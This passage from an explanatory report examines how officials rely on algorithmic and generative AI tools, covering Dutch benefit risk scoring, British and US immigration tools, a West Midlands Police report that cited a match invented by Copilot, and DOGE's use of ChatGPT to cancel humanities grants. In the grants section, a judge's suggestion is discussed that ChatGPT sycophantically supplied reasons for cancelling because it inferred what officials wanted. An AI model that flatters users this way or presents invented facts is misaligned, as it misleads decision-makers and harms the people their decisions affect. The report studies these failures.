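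The letter has no data showing that doctors redirected their attention in this way. The three-year study of doctors supports the optimistic view better, as do experiments in which AI helped people learn. Fan describes one by Kumar and colleagues, with 968 participants, in which people became substantially better at empathetic communication after practising with an AI that evaluated and guided them. The autopilot comparison is less helpful because, as Budzyń and colleagues point out in their reply, excessive automation has weakened pilots' manual skills.

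Agencies can safely let a skill fade if nobody needs it to catch a tool's errors or to take over when the tool fails. People lose little by forgetting long division because calculators are almost never wrong, but many government tools are not comparable. The Home Office's pilot summaries were far less reliable, and someone had to be able to recognise their faults. For skills that are still needed, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

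### A trial in one office

An office about to introduce a summary tool could test all three claims by giving the tool to a randomly chosen half of its teams immediately and to the rest two years later. Before the rollout and every six months afterwards, officials in both groups would decide closed cases with well-established outcomes, without the tool and under supervision. Supervision matters because 35% of the people in the no-AI group of Shen and Tamkin's first pilot used AI anyway, and about 25% did so in the next pilot despite explicit warnings.

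People may try harder in a supervised test than on an ordinary day, so the office should also switch the tool off on random days. Experienced staff should then decide a sample of those days' cases again, without knowing which group made the original decisions. Computer logs could show whether officials with the tool opened fewer documents or spent less time on them.

New recruits would need a separate trial. One group would learn the work without the tool for their first year, another would use it from the start, and a third could use a version that comments on their own drafts instead of giving them a summary.

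If officials' test scores had a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points, about 100 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. The office would need more people because it is assigning whole teams, whose members tend to work alike.

If experienced officials who use the tool fell behind in the supervised tests, they would have lost ability and would need regular practice without the tool. If they kept up in the tests but made worse decisions on days when the tool was off, they would still have the skill but not be fully using it, and retraining would probably do little. If only the recruits fell behind, the office should teach recruits the work before giving them the tool.

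## Benefit and immigration systems that steered caseworkers

An official with the skills a case requires can still decide it badly if the agency has set up the tool to favour one answer. Official inquiries, court records and disclosed documents describe three systems that raise this concern. One selected benefit claims for checks in the Netherlands, one recommended immigration action in Britain and one recommended detention in the United States. In all three, an official formally made the decision.

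Human review was largely absent from two other failures. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading people's annual income evenly across the year, and Michigan's MiDAS system accused people of unemployment fraud, mostly without an official examining the case first. Neither was over-reliance in the strict sense, because officials rarely had a chance to notice the error.

### How the Dutch model chose claims to check

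The Netherlands pays childcare benefit in advance, and its benefits agency checks many claims and recovers overpayments afterwards. From April 2013 to November 2019, the agency also ran a risk model each month before it paid childcare and rent benefits. The model scored new applications and changes to existing ones using weighted indicators, and staff checked those with the highest scores.

Staff decided what each person should receive, but when a new application was flagged, the agency withheld payment until somebody finished the check. Flagged claimants who were already receiving benefits kept their old amount in the meantime.

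Dienst Toeslagen's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), counts almost 93,000 flagged applications, about 67,000 for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. This could mean that the model was good at finding mistakes, staff treated a flag as evidence of a mistake, or the rules were so strict that most checks would have found a fault. To tell these explanations apart, the agency would have had to mix in some randomly chosen applications without telling staff which ones the model had flagged.

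### A reason that officials could not see

One indicator in the model was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated after a tip-off in April 2017. Its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, found this use of nationality unlawful because the agency could have used less intrusive information. The report also found the practice discriminatory because the agency had no objective justification for treating people differently by nationality.

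A second indicator used the age of a person's citizen service number. A government analysis in April 2022 found that this also had a discriminatory effect, probably because people who have moved to the Netherlands tend to have newer numbers. The people selected for checks were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials reviewing a flagged application were not told why the model had given it a high score. The benefits agency later examined a sample of case files and found no record of nationality in them. Officials could therefore handle every file fairly without realising that nationality had helped determine which files they received.

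Hiding the reason for a flag also makes a check harder to finish. An official who can see that the claimed childcare hours look too high can confirm the hours and close the case. Without a reason, the official has nothing specific to rule out and may search for any fault at all. The model was meant to find applications likely to contain errors, so a high score did not measure dishonesty. A parliamentary inquiry found in 2024 that the agency had confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud.

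Outsiders also had trouble finding the reason. In July 2017 the tax administration, which then included the benefits agency, told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select childcare claims for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of the benefits agency admitted that its answers had been incorrect or incomplete.

### Harm from the model and harm from the rules

In the childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments that could reach thousands of euros. The model was only one cause. For years, parents could lose the whole benefit if they could not prove that they had paid a small part of their childcare costs. The national ombudsman called the agency's approach disproportionately harsh in 2017, and an advisory committee later concluded that the agency had deliberately exceeded the limits of enforcement. A separate anti-fraud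 team investigated suspected organised abuse.

The benefits agency tried to find out whether staff had treated people flagged by the model more harshly than people selected in other ways. It compared how staff handled 1,200 applications selected by the model and 1,200 selected by other checks. Staff had phoned the applicant or a third party, such as a nursery, in 140 of the cases selected by the model and 83 of the others.

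The study also counted reminder letters. Without a reminder, the agency could cut a benefit as soon as someone failed to answer its questions fully. Among childcare applicants who had not answered fully, 71 of the 221 selected by the model received a reminder (32%), compared with 14 of 197 in the comparison group (7%). Most people in both groups received no reminder, so this harshness did not depend on the model.

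Dienst Toeslagen concluded that staff showed no sign of handling cases more harshly after the model selected them. But staff had also received the comparison cases as high-risk, either because the benefit was large or because an official had marked the person for future checks. The study therefore cannot show whether a high-risk label of any kind makes officials stricter. The agency acknowledges that the rent comparison was also unsuitable because many of those applications received no manual check. Two outside professors validated the design and results, but the reviewers recorded only which steps staff had taken, not whether their decisions were right.

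Even if staff treated everyone alike, a discriminatory model would expose some groups to bad decisions more often. Suppose staff wrongly cut the benefit in 20% of the cases they check, whatever the applicant's nationality. If the model selects 10% of non-citizens and 5% of citizens for checking, then 2% of non-citizens and 1% of citizens wrongly lose money. Removing nationality from the model might close the gap, but reducing the 20% error rate would require fairer rules and better decisions.

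The official findings fit this division. The parliamentary inquiry concluded that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigmatisation, and criticised its lack of statistically relevant indicators. The accountancy firm PwC found in 2023 that sharing risk scores with other public bodies had not directly caused them to reduce or stop benefits. The agency permanently shut down the model in July 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) later fined the agency for using nationality. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made the civil servants in their experiment warier of algorithms.

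### Unequal effort in Britain

The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to pick out migrants and recommend what officials should do about them. The campaign group Privacy International published *Automating the hostile environment: uncovering a secretive Home Office algorithm* (2024) after spending a year requesting documents. Training materials for the tool mention recommendations about deportations, bail conditions and the scheme that lets EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit stay there. The tool processes data that can include people's health, time in detention and movements recorded by GPS tags.

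According to Privacy International, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. If each explanation takes five minutes, rejecting eight recommendations in a day would add 40 minutes of work. An official with a daily target might therefore accept a doubtful recommendation without trusting the tool. Warning that official about automation bias would not help much, because it would not reduce the extra work.

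The emissions experiment described earlier suggests that such extra work discourages both mistaken and sound rejections. The net effect of IPIC's design therefore depends on the tool's accuracy, which the disclosed documents do not establish. Privacy International notes that thousands of people have appeared in immigration records with the wrong name, photograph or status. An official who accepted a recommendation without opening the file could miss such a mistake.

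Officials also have more time to reverse a rejection of an IPIC recommendation than to reverse an acceptance. If the recommendation is to deport someone, it would make more sense to allow more time to reverse an acceptance, because wrongly accepting it does more harm than wrongly rejecting it. The design makes it easier to follow whatever IPIC recommends, but the documents do not show that this always works against migrants. The Home Office has withheld the full list of recommendations, and some might favour the person, for example by suggesting lighter bail conditions.

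Privacy International argues that officials may rubber-stamp recommendations, but it infers this from the tool's design. The Home Office may also have a good reason to ask for explanations, since they could help it find faults in the tool.

The Home Office told the *Guardian* in November 2024 that IPIC follows rules and does not learn from data, and that a person remains responsible for every decision. Whether IPIC learns from data affects whether it counts as AI, but officials who disagree with it face the same extra work either way.

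The Home Office says it withholds details because migrants could submit false information to obtain a better recommendation. Privacy International replies that a general list of recommendations would not reveal how to do this. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, found in a decision notice that the Home Office could withhold the remaining material under an exemption for the operation of immigration controls.

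The dispute has since moved from access to documents to whether the tool is legal. On 18 August 2025 Privacy International asked the same regulator to investigate how IPIC and a second tool, used to review electronic monitoring, process migrants' data (*Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). Computer Weekly reports that the 94-page submission could lead to a ban on unlawful use of the tools.

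### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people it believes it can deport, and can choose whether to detain or release many of them. In January 2013 it introduced the Risk Classification Assessment nationwide to help officers make that choice. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes how the tool works and analyses New York records obtained by the New York Civil Liberties Union.

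An officer interviews the person and records any vulnerability, such as pregnancy or serious illness. The software combines the answers with criminal and immigration records, then rates the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding as low, medium or high. Originally it could also recommend release, detention with the possibility of bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. The officer had to agree or disagree with the recommendation but give reasons only for disagreeing, so disagreeing took more work, as it did with IPIC. A supervisor made the final decision.

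According to Koulish and Evans, ICE then stopped the tool from recommending bond in February 2015, under President Obama, and from recommending release in June 2017, under President Trump. The Department of Homeland Security confirmed the second change and said it had made it to match Trump's order to end "catch and release", according to the ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*.

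Sources agree less about which recommendations the tool could still make. ICE said in 2018 that it could still recommend bond or leave the decision to an officer. Koulish and Evans found no bond recommendations in New York after February 2015, but they also describe cases that the tool referred to a supervisor. It is therefore more accurate to say that the tool stopped recommending release than that it recommended detention for everyone.

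### Detention before and after

The clearest figures come from *Velesaca v. Wolf*, a lawsuit over detention in New York. In it, Judge Hellerstein summarises an analysis by David Hausman, then a doctoral student at Stanford, of people whom the tool rated low risk on both measures.

| Decision on low-risk people | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
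| Detained with bond available | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| Detained without bond | 465 (53%) | 310 (96%) |

The first column combines the years before and after ICE removed the bond option, which hides an earlier increase. Koulish and Evans report that ICE detained 35% of low-risk people without bond in 2014, about 67% after the February 2015 change, and between 80% and 100% from 2017. Among everyone ICE could legally release, the share rose from 60% in 2014 to 92% in 2015 and 98% by 2018, so most of the increase in this wider group came before Trump took office.

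The tool's risk ratings also changed in February 2015. The date a person had entered the country became the main factor in the absconding rating, and drug possession led to a medium danger rating instead of a low one. Koulish and Evans say these changes reflected the government's enforcement priorities. An officer might notice that release was no longer on the list, but could easily take a higher risk rating as a finding about the person when it reflected an enforcement priority.

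### Did the tool influence the officers?

Override records suggest that officers had turned against release before the tool stopped recommending it, so the change brought the tool into line with decisions they were already making. Among people rated a low danger to the public, supervisors overrode about 15% of recommendations in February 2017 and almost 40% in May. The rate fell quickly in June, when the new version stopped recommending release.

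Koulish and Evans argue that this was part of a longer pattern. ICE judged the tool partly by how often staff overrode it, so its designers could make it look more effective by changing its recommendations to suit staff. In an office that detained everyone, a tool that always recommended detention would have an override rate of zero but would no longer independently check staff's judgement.

Removing an option can still affect officers who had not made up their minds. Before June 2017, officers had to explain why they wanted to detain a low-risk person, but once the tool recommended detention, they had to explain a release instead. This might have influenced individual decisions, but the New York data cannot isolate its effect. Arrest policy changed in the same months, with officers under orders to treat all immigration violations alike, and the data included no comparison group that kept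 the old tool.

National figures have the same weakness. The complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* quotes a news report that detentions of people with no criminal history tripled to more than 43,000 in 2017. The news report presents this as an immediate effect of removing the release option, but the option was removed around the middle of the year, and ICE was also arresting more people without criminal records. Even before then, the tool rarely recommended release. It did so only 0.6% of the time by December 2013, according to a government report cited by the ABA Journal.

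Whether ICE manipulated its officers depends on what they knew. The agency emailed senior managers in its field offices about the February 2015 scoring changes, so it did not hide them from everyone. Officers who knew the tool could no longer recommend release were following policy when they agreed to detain, but those who thought its recommendation still reflected a full assessment of risk were misled. The records do not show how many officers were in each group.

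### ICE's denial and the court's order

ICE denied in court that its New York office had a policy of refusing release. A senior official said that staff reviewed each case individually, and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 financial year involved people with a criminal conviction or pending charges. The high share of such arrests may explain a high overall detention rate, but not why detention rose so sharply among people ICE's tool rated low risk.

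Immigration judges provided a partial check on these decisions. The plaintiffs said that judges granted bond to about 40% of detained people once they had a full hearing, which could take weeks or months to arrange. Judges may have seen new evidence, so ICE was not necessarily wrong in all of those cases. One of the two named plaintiffs, who had convictions for drunk driving, was refused bond at his hearing.

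On 31 March 2020 Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction against ICE. The plaintiffs had to show that they were likely to win, but the injunction was not a final ruling. A 2022 agreement gave people arrested by ICE's New York office the right to an individual assessment, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE*. The plaintiffs' lawyers returned to court in March 2025 because ICE's data suggested that it was still denying release to almost everyone. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* reports that a judge then ordered the agency to comply and placed it under continued monitoring.

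### Testing the design as well as the officials

Training officials to be more sceptical would not solve these problems on its own. A Dutch official could not question a reason that never appeared on the screen, and a sceptical Home Office official would still have more forms to complete. Agencies therefore also need to test how they have set up a tool. The human oversight rules discussed in a later section do not always require this.

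Showing officials the reasons for a flag helps but isn't enough, and it can create a new risk. An official who sees that an applicant's nationality raised the score might object to the model, or might become more suspicious of the applicant. An agency should remove discriminatory indicators before it shows officials the rest. It could then test whether the flag itself makes officials stricter by having other officials decide some flagged cases again without seeing the flag.

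The effect of unequal effort is easier to test. The Home Office could require a short reason for every decision in even-numbered cases and keep the current rule in odd-numbered ones. If officials rejected more recommendations in the even-numbered cases, a similar blind review would show whether the extra rejections were right.

Override rates can fall simply because a tool starts recommending what officials already do, so an agency that removes an option from the tool needs a different comparison. It could run the old and new versions on the same cases and count how many recommendations change. If it tried the new version in some offices first, it could also check whether final decisions changed only in those offices. Officials should receive a dated notice of every change that states plainly whether new evidence or a new policy prompted it.

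## Two inquiries into generative AI: a football ban and cancelled humanities grants

The systems in the previous section were part of their agencies' official procedures. In the two cases below, staff used general-purpose chatbots to gather support for a decision and did not tell the officials accountable for it. A parliamentary inquiry, a police inspection and an American lawsuit later uncovered much of what happened.

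In each case, staff may have trusted the chatbot too much, or they may have already wanted a certain conclusion and used the chatbot to support it. Checking the output can catch mistakes caused by too much trust, but staff who have already decided have little reason to check.

### A recommendation to ban away fans

Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. On 16 October it emerged that Maccabi's fans could not attend. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, later explained the decision to MPs, according to Hansard (2026), Parliament's official record. West Midlands Police recommended the ban. A safety advisory group, which brings together the police, the council and others, also advised it, and Birmingham City Council made the decision.

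The police had real reasons to worry about the match. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by a cross-party committee of MPs, says that in early September the force received intelligence of a call among some local communities to "arm themselves". The force still planned at first for away fans to attend. It changed its position after 1 October, when an officer held a video call with Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.

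Nobody recorded the call, and the officer threw away his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. But official Dutch documents, including a letter from Amsterdam's mayor and a report by the justice inspectorate, also described the disorder in the city. They broadly agree that some Maccabi fans caused trouble first and that some local people then responded with antisemitic violence. Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary and head of the police inspectorate, found in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) that the force had reviewed several official Dutch reports before it changed its mind. The force could therefore have noticed when a claim about Amsterdam was wrong.

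### False claims before and after the ban

On 7 October a police commander briefed the safety group orally. Cooke considered the briefing largely accurate, apart from a colleague's error about the number of Palestinian flags burned in Amsterdam. The Home Affairs Committee found that the police had listed Jewish groups among those with concerns about the match, although they had not yet consulted Birmingham's Jewish community and had spoken only to a national charity, the Community Security Trust.

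The next day the gold commander, the officer in charge of strategy, asked the group to review whether away fans should attend. The group's chair wanted a "slightly more clear rationale", and the gold commander replied on 10 October with a letter containing several false or exaggerated claims. On 16 October the group heard a second oral briefing, which did not repeat those claims, and advised banning away fans.

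After heavy public criticism, the chair asked the police for a written report. The silver commander, who was responsible for the operational plan, prepared it for a meeting on 24 October. The report repeated the letter's errors and added more.

| Police claim | Earliest paper known to contain it | Contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People were thrown into the river | Letter of 10 October | Pro-Palestinian protesters apparently threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
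| Maccabi fans set fire to Palestinian flags | Letter of 10 October | One report of one person trying to burn one flag |
| The disorder targeted Muslim communities | Letter of 10 October | Fans targeted individuals, and there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Report of 24 October | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| Several Dutch officers were injured | Report of 24 October | One officer suffered hearing loss |
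| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | Report of 24 October | There was no such match |

The invented West Ham match cannot have caused the original ban, because the police first reported the match to the group eight days after the ban was imposed. The claims about the river and the flags came before the ban. The police did not repeat them to the group on 16 October, but its chair had received the letter, and Cooke says the errors would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation.

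The later errors could still have helped keep the ban in place. The chair said that the group would use the report of 24 October for "a wholly fresh consideration", and the fans remained excluded. The police conduct watchdog said that the report "underpinned" the ban, which makes more sense if the watchdog meant the decision to keep the ban, since the report could not have supported the decision to impose it.

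### What came from Copilot

An interviewee from the force told Cooke's inspectors that the West Ham match came from a Microsoft Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination", the usual term for false information that an LLM presents as fact. Copilot writes its answers word by word from search results and patterns learned in training, and it can produce a plausible sentence that no source supports. The police report gave the competition and an exact date for the match, which made the entry look copied from a fixture list. Anyone who checked a fixture list would have found the mistake.

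The committee also saw confidential evidence that a Copilot query had produced some of the main claims about Amsterdam, including some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October. Neither the committee nor Cooke published the query or identified all the claims that came from it.

Some of the errors had human sources. Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers when discussing a different match, in Paris. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, later called the figure a "professional assumption". The letter of 10 October gave the number of officers in Amsterdam as 2,000. This matches the force's record of the Dutch briefing, but the Dutch commanders told inspectors the number was 1,200. Readers of the police papers could not tell Copilot's mistakes from the officers'.

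### Denials to Parliament

On 1 December Guildford told the committee that the West Ham reference came from "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search had produced it. On 6 January he said the force did not use AI and the reference came from a Google search. On 12 January he wrote to the committee to correct this, saying that the source was Copilot and that he had believed his earlier answer.

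The committee accepted that nobody had told Guildford about Copilot before he gave evidence in January, and concluded that he had not intentionally misled MPs. But others in the force knew by then, and the committee had asked him specifically about AI five weeks earlier. It criticised him for a "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". He has since retired.

The Google explanation points to a wider problem. In *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* (Jacques, 2026), the lawyer James Arrowsmith notes that AI has entered workplaces unnoticed through search engines and browser plug-ins. Staff who use it this way may think they are only searching the web, so a manager would learn more by asking which page a claim came from than by asking whether anyone used AI.

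In the press, Jacques wrongly reports that Cooke found that Guildford himself had compiled the false intelligence with AI. Cooke's letter contains no such finding.

### The conduct investigation

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, opened an investigation in January 2026. IOPC (2026) announced on 26 August that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It sees signs that Guildford, one of the officers and the staff member may have committed gross misconduct, and is investigating the other two officers for possible misconduct.

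According to the IOPC, the staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC also says that Guildford may have failed to ensure the report of 24 October received proper scrutiny, and that the notices do not necessarily mean disciplinary proceedings will follow.

The inspectorate published its full findings soon afterwards, as Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports. It recommended that chief constables introduce strong quality checks on any intelligence that staff prepare with AI. It also wants new guidance under which members of safety groups would declare any use of AI and always treat AI-generated material as needing human verification. West Midlands Police says it has barred the use of AI in similar intelligence work. This may achieve little on its own,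 since evidence seen by the committee suggests that the use of Copilot was already unauthorised.

### Had the police already decided?

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs, had influenced the police recommendation. The committee agreed. The officers' bias resembles the selective adherence tested in the experiments described earlier, except that the officers also gathered the evidence.

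The timing supports this conclusion. On 8 October, two days before the first letter known to contain AI material, the Home Office asked the national football policing unit about a possible ban. The unit replied within four minutes that the working assumption was no away fans, and that it suspected this would be the final outcome. The letter of 10 October answered a request for reasons, and the longer report came after the ban was already in place and had been criticised. The committee says the group accepted the recommendation on very little evidence and then gave the police a chance to "further harden their evidence".

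The errors also suggest a preferred conclusion, because seven of the eight inaccuracies Cooke lists in the report of 24 October made either the disorder or the Maccabi fans sound worse. If the mistakes had been random, some should have made the fans look better. The eighth, the West Ham match, did not obviously support any argument, and its inclusion looks more like over-reliance by people who did not check.

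The two explanations therefore fit different parts of the case. The police probably would have recommended a ban without Copilot, but they trusted its output enough to put an invented match in an official report. This judgement could change if investigators publish the query. If someone asked Copilot for examples of violence by Maccabi fans, the question would have slanted the answer. If staff made the query before 8 October, Copilot could have influenced the recommendation from the start.

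Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism, political interference or malign intent had influenced individual officers. The committee found no conspiracy, but could not rule out political pressure on the decision as a whole. The safety group included councillors who had campaigned against the match.

### One question about a thousand grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds scholars, writers and research institutions. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and individual grant holders sued, and on 7 May 2026 a federal judge in New York, Colleen McMahon, ruled in their favour in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

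President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff responded by rating Biden-era grants as having a high, medium, low or no connection to DEI and related subjects. According to McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two officials from Trump's cost-cutting body, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then took over. Neither had previous experience in government or in judging humanities projects.

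Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had rated as unconnected to DEI. He gave ChatGPT each project's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and explain its answer, all in fewer than 120 characters.

Fox did not define DEI and testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh never read the grant applications. The words "at all" also made the test very easy to meet, since almost any project about people has some link to identity or culture. Asking for the answer first made the explanations less useful, because an LLM writes in order and the yes or no was already fixed when it reached the explanation.

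Two of the results show how little a yes could mean:

- **Plastics in cities:** A historian was studying how the plastics industry had persuaded American cities to change their building codes and waste programmes. ChatGPT answered yes, summarised the project without mentioning diversity or inclusion, and added "#DEI".
- **Flap books:** A library project planned to digitise old medical books with movable paper flaps so that readers could still use the flaps on screen. ChatGPT said that this promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

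### A signature without a decision

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings and sent the lists to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair. Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the explanations, and he later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to cancel. When lawyers showed him the flap-book entry, he agreed that it mischaracterised the project.

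McDonald objected even though he didn't know where the explanations came from. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no connection to DEI, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. DOGE staff drafted the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an email account outside the NEH.

The two officials also pressured McDonald. Fox wrote to him on 31 March that they were "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up. Trying to influence an official with a false statement is manipulation in the sense used here, and colleagues did it, not the chatbot or its developer.

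Grant holders knew even less than McDonald. The letter of 1 April mentioned the president's agenda and told them that their projects no longer matched the agency's needs and priorities. It did not mention ChatGPT or give the reason recorded in the spreadsheet, so a historian of plastics could not have pointed out the mistake.

### What the judge decided

McMahon held that the cancellations violated First Amendment free speech rights and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. She also held that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants. Congress gave power over them to the NEH's chair, advised by a council, but McMahon found that DOGE officials had made the decisions.

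She did not let those officials shift responsibility to ChatGPT. In her account, they controlled the selection, and ChatGPT's explanations were one of several factors they used, along with keyword searches and the grants' Biden-era dates.

The plaintiffs also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary under the law that normally governs agency decisions, but McMahon did not decide that claim. The ruling therefore leaves open whether an official who does have authority over grants may rely on a one-line answer from a chatbot.

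The government had argued that the dispute belonged in a specialist court for contract claims, citing two emergency Supreme Court orders. McMahon rejected this argument, but jurisdiction would be an obvious issue in any appeal.

### Did ChatGPT's answers matter?

Some evidence suggests that the officials trusted thin information. Cavanaugh defended the spreadsheet descriptions as "thorough", and Fox used ChatGPT's answers without knowing what "DEI" meant in them. They also left absurd explanations in the lists, which someone carefully constructing a pretext would probably have removed.

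The evidence that officials had reached their conclusion before using ChatGPT is much stronger. Before his first meeting with NEH leaders on 12 March, Fox had searched the grants for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality" and sorted them under headings that included "Craziest Grants". He testified that his later review, for which he used ChatGPT, was meant to find additional grants to terminate. McDonald described the aim as "a clean slate", and another NEH leader testified that the DOGE officials eventually wanted to cancel anything that did not fit the new administration's priorities.

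The outcome supports the same conclusion. About 1,477 grants were listed for cancellation, and only about 40 from the Biden years survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. If ChatGPT answered no for more than 40 grants, the officials must have cancelled some that it had cleared. A perfectly accurate tool might therefore have saved very few grants.

Fox and Cavanaugh seem to have cared little whether individual answers were right. Warning them about hallucinations probably would not have made a difference, but requiring them to get the council's advice or let the acting chair decide might have.

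McMahon also writes that it would "hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied those reasons to please them. This would be sycophancy, which the experiments described earlier show can happen. Her evidence is that many of the answers contained little reasoning.

That evidence also fits a simpler explanation. A model's honest answers could include too many yeses because the question covered any connection at all, and its explanations would be thin because of the length limit. The question did not reveal which answer Fox wanted. Whether ChatGPT could have inferred it depends partly on how he submitted the descriptions, because if he used a separate conversation for each one, the model would not have had access to the others.

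Researchers could check McMahon's suggestion with a paired-prompt test like the one described earlier, comparing ChatGPT's answers to Fox's question with its answers when the user hopes to cancel grants or to protect them. They could also replace "at all" in the question with a definition of DEI to see how much the wording alone affected the answers.

### How a claim loses its origin

In both cases, senior people received an AI-generated claim without learning where it came from. In Birmingham, a staff member's search result went into the silver commander's report, which the most senior level of the force approved before it went to the safety group. Guildford later defended the report before Parliament. Each person could reasonably have assumed that someone earlier had checked the claim.

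The claims also carried more authority in a police intelligence report, where the safety group read them, than they would have in a chatbot window. Cooke notes that the force sent unusually many senior representatives to the group's meetings, and that the force's emphasis left members little choice but to accept a ban. The report also bypassed the normal safeguard, because some of its material never went through the force's intelligence unit and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing it.

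Adding more people to such a chain helps only if they check independently. If four people handle a claim and each has a 30% chance of checking it, there is a 24% chance that nobody does. The risk is much higher if each assumes the others have checked. In Skitka's flight simulator study, a second person watching the display did not reduce errors either.

An outside check can easily fail, as it did with the police and crime commissioner, an elected official who oversees the force. In December he told MPs that he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence. At the same hearing he quoted at length from the Dutch inspectorate's report, which contradicted that intelligence.

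Agencies could show where claims come from by requiring a source beside each factual statement, with the name of the person who opened that source. The claim about the West Ham match would have failed this check immediately because there was no page to cite. A general note that staff had used AI to prepare a report would help less, since readers still wouldn't know which claims to check. Source references also help catch human errors, such as the mistaken claim about 5,000 officers, who had actually been in Paris.

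This would not have saved the humanities grants. McDonald doubted some of the explanations even without knowing their source, and the officials with real control ignored him.

### What inquiries can find out

Inquiries are good at establishing who knew what and when, and these two uncovered cases that a survey of staff would probably have missed. Cooke's team examined about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people, one of whom contradicted the chief constable about AI. In the American case, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned generative AI. McMahon ordered it to produce more. The roughly 3,700 additional documents, along with sworn testimony, showed how the officials had used ChatGPT.

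Investigators still depend on surviving records, and they cannot establish what the Dutch commanders said on 1 October because the original notes are gone. The force's record-keeping problems also extended beyond this match. Joyce (2026), in *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26*, found that poor records were a common cause of weaknesses across the audits of the force and its commissioner.

Inquiries like these cannot show how often such errors happen. These two cases came to light because the decisions were controversial, the errors were easy to ridicule, and journalists, MPs or plaintiffs had reasons to investigate. A false but believable sentence in a routine briefing would attract none of this attention. The cases also don't show how many officials used a chatbot, checked its answer and found the mistake in time.

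Joyce's team did no audit work specifically on the Maccabi case. To estimate how often AI-generated falsehoods appear in police reports, an auditor would have to choose reports at random and trace their factual claims to a source. If auditors checked 300 reports this way and found no such falsehoods, the true rate would probably be below 1%. If they found falsehoods in six reports, the rate would be about 2%, and the force could then see whether those errors had affected any decisions.

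## Military targeting

Investigators could trace the errors behind the football ban and the cancelled grants because they obtained documents and testimony. Armed forces keep most such records secret, so much of the evidence about targeting tools comes from unnamed officials talking to journalists. Mistakes are also harder to correct because the people targeted in an air strike cannot appeal the decision.

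### From sensor to strike

The main American targeting tool is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to combat units. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the system puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted communications on a single map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

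Computer-vision models search the images and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst then checks the label. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) explains that soldiers narrow the results to targets they may lawfully attack, rank them and assign them to units. Maven helps by comparing the available aircraft and weapons on measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The strike request then goes up the chain of command for approval, and analysts later use the same system to assess the damage.

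Maven also includes LLMs, which can look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude did this work when the United States went to war with Iran in 2026. Anthropic had a dispute with the Pentagon that year over limits on military use, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. As with the asylum summaries, changing the model would require new tests.

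### What the speed figures compare

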